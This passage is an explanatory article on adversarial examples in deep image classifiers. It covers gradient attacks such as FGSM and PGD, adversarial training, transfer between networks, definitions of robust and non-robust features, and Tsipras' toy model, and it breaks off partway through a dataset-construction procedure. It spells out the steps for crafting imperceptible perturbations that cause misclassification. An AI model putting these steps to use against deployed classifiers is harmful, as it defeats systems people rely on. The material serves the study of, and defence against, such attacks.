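# Adversarial features and robust features in deep networks

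## What adversarial examples and features are

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although a person would still label it correctly. In an example from the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but labels it a wombat once a pattern of noise too faint to see is added. People were evading classifiers before deep networks existed. By 2004, spammers could beat simple filters by adding innocent words to their messages. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described adversarial examples for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

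The two pictures of the panda look the same, yet the network's outputs for them differ as much as they might for photographs of two different animals. The perturbation must have changed some property that the network detects. Researchers call such properties *features*. Since 2019, much of the research on adversarial examples has been about which features a small perturbation can and cannot change, and why networks depend on the fragile ones.

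### Inside an image classifier

An image classifier receives each image as a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a research dataset of colour photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each input $x$ is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The network transforms this list in stages called hidden layers. In the simplest design, each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a nonlinear function to each sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The results are the layer's activations, and each position in the layer is a hidden unit.

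The last hidden layer is the representation layer. Its activations form a vector $h$, which a linear readout converts directly into class scores. Each class $c$ has a weight vector $w_c$ and a score, or logit, $z_c = w_c \cdot h$, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. ResNet-18, a common image network, computes 1,000 class scores from a representation of only 512 numbers, as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Because the readout is linear, a perturbation that switches the prediction from class $j$ to class $k$ has to move $h$ far enough along $w_k - w_j$. The earlier layers turn an invisible change in the pixels into this movement of $h$.

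Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the network does worse. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and training repeatedly uses it to make small changes to the weights that lower the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the pixels to make small changes to the image that raise the loss.

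### How large a change counts as small

The definition has to limit the perturbation, because an attacker free to change anything could replace the panda with another animal. Stevinson and colleagues define $x' = x + \delta$ as an adversarial example for a classifier $f$ if the perturbation $\delta$ satisfies $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$ and $f(x') \ne f(x)$. In a targeted attack, $f(x')$ must also equal a class that the attacker chose in advance. The bound $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and $x$ and $x'$ form a pair.

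The subscript $p$ specifies the norm, the rule for measuring the size of $\delta$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers often rescale to run from 0 to 1. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon = 8/255$ lets each value change by up to eight levels in either direction. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0, because the result must still be a valid image. All 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture can change by the full eight levels at once. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the total size of the perturbation across the whole image. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the attacker can shift one value by half its range and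 leave the others alone, or shift every value by about 2.3 levels. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times that budget, so results under one norm are weak evidence about results under the other.

The formula uses the norm as a substitute for a human observer, which works well only while $\varepsilon$ is small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, note that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image a uniform grey. They also show $\ell_2$ perturbations of handwritten digits that are large enough to confuse a person.

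### Finding the perturbation

Random noise is rarely as harmful as an adversarial perturbation of the same size, and a single linear unit shows why. Suppose the unit computes $w \cdot x$ over $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers an attacker who moves each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. Every small change then pushes the sum the same way, and the output grows by $\varepsilon m n$. If $n = 3072$, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and, for illustration, every weight has magnitude 0.01, the output grows by about 0.96. If the signs of the changes are random instead, the changes mostly cancel and the output typically moves by about 0.017, some 55 times less.

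A deep network's loss is roughly linear over small changes to its input. Goodfellow and his co-authors therefore took the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moved every pixel by $\varepsilon$ according to the gradient's sign. This attack, the fast gradient sign method, needs only one gradient computation. In their demonstration on a large image network, shifting each value by about one level in 255 changed the label. For a linear classifier, the method finds the worst perturbation exactly. One such classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, went from 1.6% error to 99% with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1, a visible change that leaves the digits legible.

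The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it runs as follows.

1. Start at $x^0$, a random point within the budget around the original image $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point $x^t$, with respect to the pixels, for the correct label $y$.
3. Move each pixel value by a step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
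4. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original back to the edge of the budget, and keep all values within the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

In one line, with $\theta$ for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

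This attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts as a success. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the desired class $y_{\text{target}}$ and the plus sign with a minus, so that each step lowers the loss for that class. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced a targeted version for ImageNet, a collection of photographs with a thousand classes, because untargeted attacks there tended to produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, and this produced errors such as mistaking a dog for an aeroplane. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the procedure rescales the gradient to a fixed length at each step, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer than that.

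Repeating the step helps because the linear approximation becomes less accurate as the image changes. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), the same three researchers reported that the one-step attack produced an error rate of about 63 to 69% on ImageNet for budgets of 2 to 32 levels, while iterating towards the least likely class caused misclassification in more than 99% of cases.

PGD is only a search, so failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists. Mądry and colleagues investigated how much it misses by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do significantly better, but acknowledged that such attacks might miss isolated points with higher loss.

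### Training against the attack

Adversarial training turns the attack into part of the learning procedure. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues wrote the adversarial version as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

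$\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which images and labels are drawn, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates. For each batch of training images, one runs PGD against the current weights, replaces the images with their perturbed copies, keeps the original labels, and takes an ordinary training step. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because the gradient at the worst perturbation is then a valid direction for lowering the maximum. Real networks don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately, so the case for the method is experimental, based on the adversarial loss falling steadily during training.

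The strength of the inner attack matters a good deal. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean images and one-step adversarial examples, and the error rate on such adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. But when Mądry's group trained networks against the one-step attack with larger budgets, the networks overfitted to that attack and showed no robustness against PGD. A network trained on ordinary data is called a standard model, and an adversarially trained one is called a robust model, though "robust" always means robust to a stated attack within a stated budget.

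Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. In 2017, Mądry's group trained a CIFAR-10 network with seven PGD steps of 2/255 each and a budget of 8/255. It scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. Only the attack changed between the last three scores, so robust accuracy under any one attack is an upper limit on the network's accuracy against the worst perturbation within the budget.

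Standard models lose almost all their accuracy under attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) measured a standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy at 95.25% on clean images and 0.0% under a PGD attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Their robust model scored 90.83% on clean images and 70.90% under the same attack. These figures are old, but the best-known experiments on features used networks of this kind.

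### Transfer between networks

A perturbation made for one network often fools another, an effect called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues observed it between networks with different architectures and between networks trained on separate portions of the data. Transfer lets an attacker without access to a model build adversarial examples on a substitute. Kurakin and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on a phone application, using printed pictures seen through the camera.

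The transfer of adversarial examples between networks also suggests that they don't come only from flaws particular to each network. If they did, a perturbation tuned to one network should have little effect on another, and averaging several networks should remove the effect. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve networks trained from different random seeds. Perturbations aimed at a single member still produced 87.9% error in the ensemble, compared with 91.1% for perturbations aimed at all twelve. The researchers also compared a deep network with a shallow, nearly linear one on digits that both got wrong. The two chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, out of nine possible wrong digits. This agreement probably has a common source, although the experiment does not identify it.

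Adversarial examples transfer only partially between networks, and how well they transfer depends on how the two networks were trained. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their 2017 robust model directly with seven-step PGD, its accuracy fell to 50.0%. Examples built on a separately trained robust copy left it at 64.2%, and examples built on a copy with standard training left it at 86.0%, slightly below its accuracy on clean images.

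### Three meanings of "feature"

Researchers use "feature" to mean a function of the input, a hidden unit, or a direction in activation space, often without saying which.

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function $f$ that maps an input to a real number, such as one that gives high values to furry animals. They shift and scale each function to have mean zero and variance one over the data, so that features are comparable. A feature need not be a property that people can name or that a network computes. The definitions of useful and robust features depend on how $f(x)$ correlates with the correct label before and after an attack. Without a qualifier, "feature" is best read in this sense of any such function.

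Earlier attempts to interpret networks often treated each hidden unit as a feature. Researchers collected the images that activated a unit most strongly and looked for what they had in common. Szegedy and colleagues found that random linear combinations of units in the higher layers picked out groups of images just as coherent as those picked out by individual units. This suggested that individual units had no special status and that meaning lay in the space of activations as a whole.

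Hence the third usage, now common in interpretability research. Stevinson and colleagues write a layer's activation vector as approximately a sum,

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j,$$

where each $v_j$ is a fixed direction standing for some property and $a_j(x)$ is how strongly the input $x$ has it. Nothing forces these directions to be perpendicular, or to be no more numerous than the layer's units.

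Each of these usages is a special case of the next. A hidden unit is a direction that runs along one axis, and a direction defines a function of the input, because projecting $h(x)$ onto it yields one number per input. But a function such as "whether the sum of all pixel values is even" may not correspond to any unit or direction in a given network. Ilyas and his co-authors connect these usages by treating the activations of the representation layer as the features their classifier uses. Still, finding a direction inside one network does not establish that there is a pattern in the data, and much of the later disagreement about fragile features concerns that difference.

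### Explanations before 2019

Most early explanations did not use features in any of these senses. Szegedy's group suggested that adversarial examples lie in improbable pockets, scattered so densely through the input space that there is one near every image, though ordinary test data almost never fall in them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the examples fill broad, continuous regions along the gradient, and blamed local linearity, which lets many tiny changes add up as described above. Ilyas and colleagues later objected that some adversarial examples violate the linear approximation and that less linear classifiers had not proved more robust. Other researchers used high-dimensional geometry to prove that, for certain distributions, any decision boundary passes close to a large fraction of inputs. This would make robustness impossible for every classifier, but adversarial training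 had by then produced reasonably robust models on real images. A third group of explanations concerned finite data. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues constructed a case in which an accurate classifier needs only one sample, while a robust one needs a number that grows with the square root of the dimension. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin argued that overfitting causes the fragility by tilting the class boundary towards the data. Ilyas and his co-authors saw no conflict with Schmidt's result, since a learner that must discard fragile signals gets less information from each image. But they rejected the idea that adversarial perturbations are only by-products of overfitting, and proposed that a standard network responds to them because it has correctly learned that the patterns they alter predict the label.

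## Describing an adversarial example as two inputs with different features

The proposal that fragile patterns predict the label is about a whole dataset. An attack changes one image at a time, so it is easier to start with one pair of inputs, the original image and the altered one, and list the features the network detects in each.

### Features that vanish, appear or survive

Choose a list of features $f_1, \dots, f_M$ and a threshold $\tau$, and count a feature as present in an input when its value there exceeds $\tau$. Every input then has a set of present features,

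$$S(x) = \{\, i : f_i(x) > \tau \,\}.$$

For a pair $x$ and $x'$, a feature has vanished if it is only in $S(x)$, appeared if it is only in $S(x')$, and survived if it is in both. Suppose a network detects round ears, bamboo and white fur in the photograph of the panda, and round ears, bamboo and brown fur in the perturbed copy. White fur has vanished, brown fur has appeared, and the round ears and bamboo have survived.

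An adversarial feature is one that the network detects in only one input of a pair. Both kinds of fur are adversarial features, and they are also perceptually adversarial because a person sees the same white fur in both pictures. The ears and the bamboo are perceptually robust because both people and the network detect them in both pictures.

Similar language is common in the research literature. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, write that in the theory of Ilyas and colleagues, an attack injects non-robust features of other classes into the image. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) distinguishes masking, in which the perturbation contains the image's own features, sometimes with the sign reversed so that they cancel, from generation, in which it adds features of another class. Crawford, Khanna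 and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, distinguish perturbations that "add or remove data features" from adversarial bugs, which exploit a quirk of one trained network without changing any feature of the data.

Stevinson and colleagues compared actual sets of features in a preliminary experiment on CLIP, a vision network trained on images and their captions. They got the features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. It turned each vector of 768 activations into 49,152 features, most of them inactive for any one image. The researchers made 10,000 pairs of inputs with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.02, about 5 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale, and counted the active features that the two inputs shared at each layer. They also computed the Jaccard similarity,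 which is the number of shared features divided by the number active in either input. It is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have no features in common. It is 2/4 for the imaginary panda.

Such a list is informative only if it captures what the attack changed. To check this, the group replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network. At layers 2, 5 and 8, the attack still worked, and accuracy on the attacked images rose from 0 to only 1 or 2%. At the last layer, it rose to 11%, but accuracy on the clean images fell from 100% to 86%, so the dictionary there lacks something that the classification depends on.

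The number of active features can also be informative. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), images attacked with PGD activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the last block of a ResNet-18. The net change is the number of features that appear minus the number that vanish, so on average at least 1.8 features must have appeared for each one originally active. The one-step attack gave a ratio of 1.02 in the same block, which could mean that hardly any features changed or that about as many vanished as appeared.

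*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, in attacks on a language model, suppressing dominant features was generally easier than activating chosen new ones. Changing a single token (a word or piece of a word) reduced the overlap with the original features to roughly 20–30%. But the attacks directly targeted the autoencoder's features, and a reader can see the changed token, so the results are weak evidence about invisible changes to images.

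All such counts depend on the threshold. If $\tau = 0.1$, a feature that falls from 0.101 to 0.099 is counted as absent, while one that falls from 5 to 0.2 is still counted as present despite losing 96% of its strength. Stevinson's group used thresholds of 0.1 and 0.001, the lower one to include weak features, and repeated the comparison with random noise to see how much of the change was specific to attacks. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also relies on a threshold. It matches each concept found in clean activations with the most similar concept in attacked ones, and counts the concept as changed if the similarity falls below the threshold. With some thresholds, in rare cases, no concept counts as changed.

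Crawford and colleagues train several copies of a network from different random starts, average the copies' outputs, and measure how far the averaged outputs for $x$ and $x'$ differ. They then divide this difference by the typical difference between clean images of the same two classes. The score is near 0 if the ensemble responds to both inputs alike, and near 1 if its responses differ as much as they typically do for clean images of the two classes. This method needs neither the list nor the threshold, but the score doesn't show which features changed.

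### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The pair description applies to any feature, even one that has nothing to do with the label. Ilyas and colleagues instead sort features by their average behaviour over the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of images and labels. They consider two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature $f$, scaled as described earlier, is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

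$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho.$$

The product $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label. If the two classes are equally common, the average of this product is the ordinary correlation coefficient, so it cannot exceed 1. Reversing the sign of a negatively correlated feature makes it useful.

A useful feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if

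$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations that the attacker may make to $x$, and the infimum is the lowest value they can produce. The attacker chooses the worst perturbation for each image separately, before the average is taken over images. A useful, non-robust feature is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho$ clearly above zero, but not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$. Its average under attack is therefore negative, which means that the attacked feature indicates the wrong class on average.

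The definitions also explain why ordinary training picks up fragile features. The classifier in this framework is the sign of a weighted sum, $b + \sum_f w_f f(x)$, and the simplest loss is minus the average of $y$ times that sum. Raising the weight $w_f$ lowers the loss at a rate of $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)]$, the feature's usefulness. This rate does not depend on the feature's robustness, so a fragile feature gains weight as quickly as a robust one of equal usefulness.

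The definitions need some adjustment when there are more than two classes. Crawford and colleagues let a feature produce one number for each class and average the number for the correct class. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) defines a feature of class $c$ as robust if it stays correlated with $c$ after the adversarial perturbation, and as non-robust if it becomes correlated with another class instead. For two classes, this is close to the original definition, because evidence against one class is evidence for the other. With ten classes, a perturbation could remove evidence for "cat" without adding evidence for any other class, which the 2026 definition does not cover.

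Nobody can examine every function of an image, so an experiment needs a specific list of features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) applies the definitions to the units of the representation layer. It treats a feature as a property of the classifier and reserves the word "pattern" for a set of inputs, such as all images that contain a stop sign.

### Where the average and the single pair disagree

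A feature can be robust on average and still change sign in many pairs. Suppose a feature equals the label (±1) on every clean image. An attack can push it towards the wrong class by only 0.2 on nine images in ten, but by 1.5 on the tenth. The average of the feature times the label under attack is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times (-0.5) = 0.67$, so the feature is robustly useful with $\gamma = 0.67$, even though an attacker can reverse its sign on a tenth of the images.

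A non-robust feature can also survive the attack in a particular pair. The definition considers the worst perturbation for each feature separately, but a real attack applies one perturbation to all of them. If two linear features point in partly opposite directions, the change that lowers one fastest raises the other. The attack may also use its limited perturbation on features that matter more to the classifier and leave a non-robust one unchanged.

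A threshold for counting a feature as present can hide small changes that matter across a dataset. In their reply to Gabriel Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), a comment on their experiments, Ilyas and his co-authors consider a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can shift by at most 0.1, too little to change its sign. If each image gets a random new label, the feature is uncorrelated with the new labels. When the attacker then shifts each image's feature towards its new label, the feature becomes 1.1 or 0.9 for cats and −0.9 or −1.1 for dogs, and its average product with the new labels rises from 0 to 0.1. With a threshold of zero, the same features count as present before and after the attack, but another network could learn from the shift. This is a reason for caution about datasets that are supposed to contain only non-robust features.

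### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had earlier built a small artificial problem in which one can calculate everything exactly, and the definitions of Ilyas's group are loosely based on it. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first coordinate of the input equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other $d$ coordinates is independent noise with a slight tilt towards the label:

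$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}, \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).$$

When $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of one weak coordinate matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak coordinates has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so its sign classifies 99.87% of inputs correctly, compared with 95% for the first coordinate alone.

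Suppose an attacker can change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon = 0.06$. Shifting each weak coordinate by 0.06 against the label moves the mean of their average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$ and lowers the average's accuracy to 0.13%. The first coordinate moves from 1 to 0.94 at worst, so it keeps its sign and still classifies 95% of inputs correctly.

How much the two inputs differ here depends on which features are listed. If the list contains the first coordinate and the average, the first coordinate survives and the average nearly always flips. But if the list contains each weak coordinate separately, counted as present when it is above zero, the two sets of features are nearly the same. An input labelled $+1$ has about 5,120 of these features. The attack pushes about 240 of them below zero and adds none, so the Jaccard similarity is about 95%, even though the attack has reversed the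 evidence in the sum of the weak coordinates, which can change the class.

Tsipras and his co-authors proved that no classifier can escape this conflict. If a classifier errs on a fraction $r$ of clean inputs and the $\ell_\infty$ budget is at least $2\eta$, its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\, r.$$

With $p = 0.95$, the limit on robust accuracy is $19r$. A classifier with 99% accuracy on clean inputs can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. The classifier that uses the average errs on 0.135% of inputs, so its limit is about 2.6%, above its actual robust accuracy of 0.13%. At an error of 5%, the limit is 95%. The classifier that uses only the first coordinate reaches this limit, so the theorem's bound cannot be lowered in general.

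After the attack, the weak coordinates of an input labelled $+1$ have the same distribution as those of a clean input labelled $-1$. If the attacked input's first coordinate is $+1$, it looks like a clean $-1$ input whose first coordinate is wrong. The classifier must give both the same label, so it gets one right only by getting the other wrong. Inputs of the first kind make up 95% of attacked inputs, and inputs of the second kind make up 5% of clean inputs. The ratio of these percentages is the factor of 19, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. More data wouldn't help, because the limit applies even to the best possible classifier for this distribution.

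The conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on the set-up, since no robust classifier for this problem can be more than 95% accurate. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar distribution on which ordinary training learns an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training learns one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. So useful non-robust features don't by themselves imply a trade-off.

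Tsipras and colleagues also analysed how a linear support vector machine, which penalises points that lie on the wrong side of the class boundary or too close to it, would train on their distribution. They assumed $\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$ and $p \le 0.975$. For 10,000 weak coordinates, this requires a mean of at least 0.04, slightly more than the 0.03 above. Ordinary training then gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives clean and robust accuracy of $p$ for any budget below 1. Linear classifiers trained on MNIST digits behaved similarly. The standard classifier gave weight even to weakly correlated pixels, while the robust one ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier.

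### The robustness of a linear feature

For any linear feature, one can calculate the worst case directly. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, takes inputs with mean zero and a feature

$$f(x) = \frac{a^\top x}{\|a\|_\Sigma}, \qquad \|a\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top],$$

where dividing by $\|a\|_\Sigma$ gives it variance one. Because $f$ is linear, $f(x+\delta) = f(x) + f(\delta)$, and the usefulness under attack splits into two parts:

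$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] &= \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \frac{y\, a^\top\delta}{\|a\|_\Sigma}\Big]\\
&= \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.
\end{aligned}$$

The label drops out of the second term because the attacker can use either $\delta$ or $-\delta$. The dual norm $\|a\|_*$ is the largest change in $a^\top x$ that a perturbation of size one can cause. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it is the sum of the absolute weights, which gives the same growth as the single linear unit attacked by Goodfellow's method. For an $\ell_2$ budget, it is the Euclidean length of $a$. The ratio therefore compares how far an attacker can move the feature with how much the feature varies naturally.

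Applied to the artificial problem, the formula gives the following values.

| Feature | Usefulness | Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, $\varepsilon = 0.06$ | Under an $\ell_2$ attack, $\varepsilon = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 0.90 | 0.84 | −1.10 |
| One weak coordinate | 0.03 | −0.03 | −1.97 |
| Average of the weak coordinates | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0.32 |

The first coordinate is robust under the $\ell_\infty$ attack and the average is not, but the reverse is true under an $\ell_2$ attack with a limit between 2 and 3. Moving one coordinate from 1 to −1 is a change of $\ell_2$ length 2, which is within the limit, while moving 10,000 coordinates by 0.03 each is a change of length 3, which exceeds it. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the norm as well as the data, and the simple contrast between one strong feature and many weak ones is specific to the $\ell_\infty$ case.

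Goh used the formula to plot the main directions of variation in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, directions that describe fine detail were less useful and less robust, and no direction was clearly both useful and fragile. But he could make useful, fragile features by combining directions. One method was to add up all the directions below a robustness threshold, each with the sign that made it agree with the label. This is the same pooling that makes the average of weak coordinates accurate.

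His second method raises a problem for the definition, because a robust, useful feature combined with a fragile, useless one can count as useful and non-robust. For example, we can add to the artificial problem a noise coordinate $z$ that is independent of the label and has a standard deviation of 0.01. The combination $x_1 + 100z$ has a usefulness of 0.64, all of it from $x_1$. An $\ell_\infty$ attack with $\varepsilon = 0.06$ can move $100z$ by 6, and the usefulness falls to −3.65. The definition therefore classes the combination as a useful non-robust feature, even though no fragile pattern in the data predicts the label.

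In their published reply, Ilyas and his co-authors accepted that their definitions allow such mixtures, but argued that their experiments rule them out. In one experiment, they attacked every image towards a different class, relabelled it as that class, and trained a new network on the result. If the features had been mixtures, the attack would have flipped only the useless part. The useful part would still have indicated the original class, which no longer matched the label, so the new network would have failed on ordinary test images, but it did not. This is good evidence that mixtures do not fully explain the result of that experiment, but it leaves the definition unchanged. Goh called finding a definition that separates the two cases an open problem, and Ilyas and his co-authors agreed that it was important.

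### Definitions based on distance and on class means

Usefulness need not be part of the definition. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, define a robust feature without any labels. Writing $s$ for the size of a change and $q$ for a probability, their condition is

$$\Pr_{x}\big[\,\exists\, x' : \mathrm{dist}(x,x') \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ |f(x)-f(x')| \ge s\,\big] \le q.$$

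They also require the feature to vary across the data, because a constant function would otherwise be perfectly robust. The robustness condition is closer to the pair description than an average is, because it limits the share of inputs that have any partner on which the feature differs by $s$ or more. The feature with $\gamma = 0.67$ above can change by 1.5 on a tenth of images, so it passes with $s = 1$ and $q = 0.1$ but fails with $q = 0.05$. The minimum size $s$ also keeps a trivial crossing of a threshold from counting as a change.

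To construct such features, Garg's group mostly used a version of the definition for whole datasets, in which moving every point by up to $\varepsilon$ must change the list of feature values only slightly. They draw a graph with one node for each data point and join two points if the distance between them is at most $T$. Each point $i$ then receives a value $v_i$. The values must average zero and have squares that sum to one, and among all such choices the method takes the one that minimises

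$$\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{joined}} (v_i - v_j)^2,$$

so that neighbours get similar values. The solution is the second eigenvector of a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Up to a reversal of all the signs, an attack changes the list of values by a distance of at most

$$2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_2^+ - \lambda_2^-}{\lambda_3^- - \lambda_2^-}},$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the $k$th smallest eigenvalue, and the plus and minus signs refer to graphs with the threshold raised or lowered by $2\varepsilon$. The bound is small if changing the threshold hardly affects the second eigenvalue and the third lies well above it.

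The clearest case is two well-separated clusters. Suppose that points in the same cluster are at most $4\varepsilon$ apart, points in different clusters are at least $10\varepsilon$ apart, and $T = 6\varepsilon$. After an attack, points in the same cluster are still at most $6\varepsilon$ apart and points in different clusters at least $8\varepsilon$ apart, so the graph has the same two components and the feature that separates them doesn't change. Garg and colleagues also proved that, in some regimes, if this kind of feature is not robust, then no feature with enough variation is. But the clusters need not match the labels. If one contained bright photographs and the other dark ones, the feature would be perfectly robust but might be useless for telling cats from dogs.

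A simpler definition compares the budget with the class means. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, treat each coordinate as a feature, with mean $\mu_i$ in one class and $-\mu_i$ in the other, and assume that the coordinates are independent once one knows the label. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, a feature is non-robust if

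$$|\mu_i| \le \varepsilon,$$

because the attacker can then move its mean to zero or past it. In the artificial problem the weak coordinates have means of 0.03, below the budget of 0.06, and the first coordinate has a mean of 0.90. The condition doesn't require the noise to be Gaussian, so it extends the problem to many other distributions. For a single coordinate it also agrees with Goh's formula, which reduces to $(|\mu_i| - \varepsilon)/\|a\|_\Sigma$ and is positive exactly when the mean exceeds the budget.

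Both rules can misdescribe a rare feature. Suppose a coordinate equals $5y$ in 1% of images and zero in the rest. Its mean is $0.05y$, so with a budget of 0.06 it counts as non-robust. But in the images that contain it, an attacker can reduce its magnitude only from 5 to 4.94. The average turns negative because of the other 99% of images, where the attack pushes a zero slightly towards the wrong class. With a threshold of 1, the feature is present in both images of every pair whose original contained it.

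## Building datasets that contain only robust or only non-robust features

Nobody can list every pattern in CIFAR-10 that a network might use, so Ilyas and colleagues changed the training images instead. Ordinary training weights features by their usefulness, so a feature that no longer correlates with the label should get almost no weight. They built four new versions of the CIFAR-10 training set, each with different features predicting the label. They then trained new networks on each version in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test images.

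### Matching the representation of a robust model

The first dataset is meant to keep only the features that a robust model uses. As before, the activations of the representation layer count as those features, and $F_C$ denotes the full set for a model $C$. The new distribution $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_R$ should satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}_R}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] = \begin{cases}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] & \text{if } f\in F_C\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

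In words, every feature the robust model uses stays as useful as before, and every other feature becomes useless. The following procedure approximates this condition, where $g(x)$ is the vector of activations in the representation layer.

1. Train a robust model on the original images by adversarial training, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training image $x$ with its label $y$, for example a frog. This is the target image.
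3. Draw another training image $x_0$ at random, without regard to $y$. Suppose it shows a truck.
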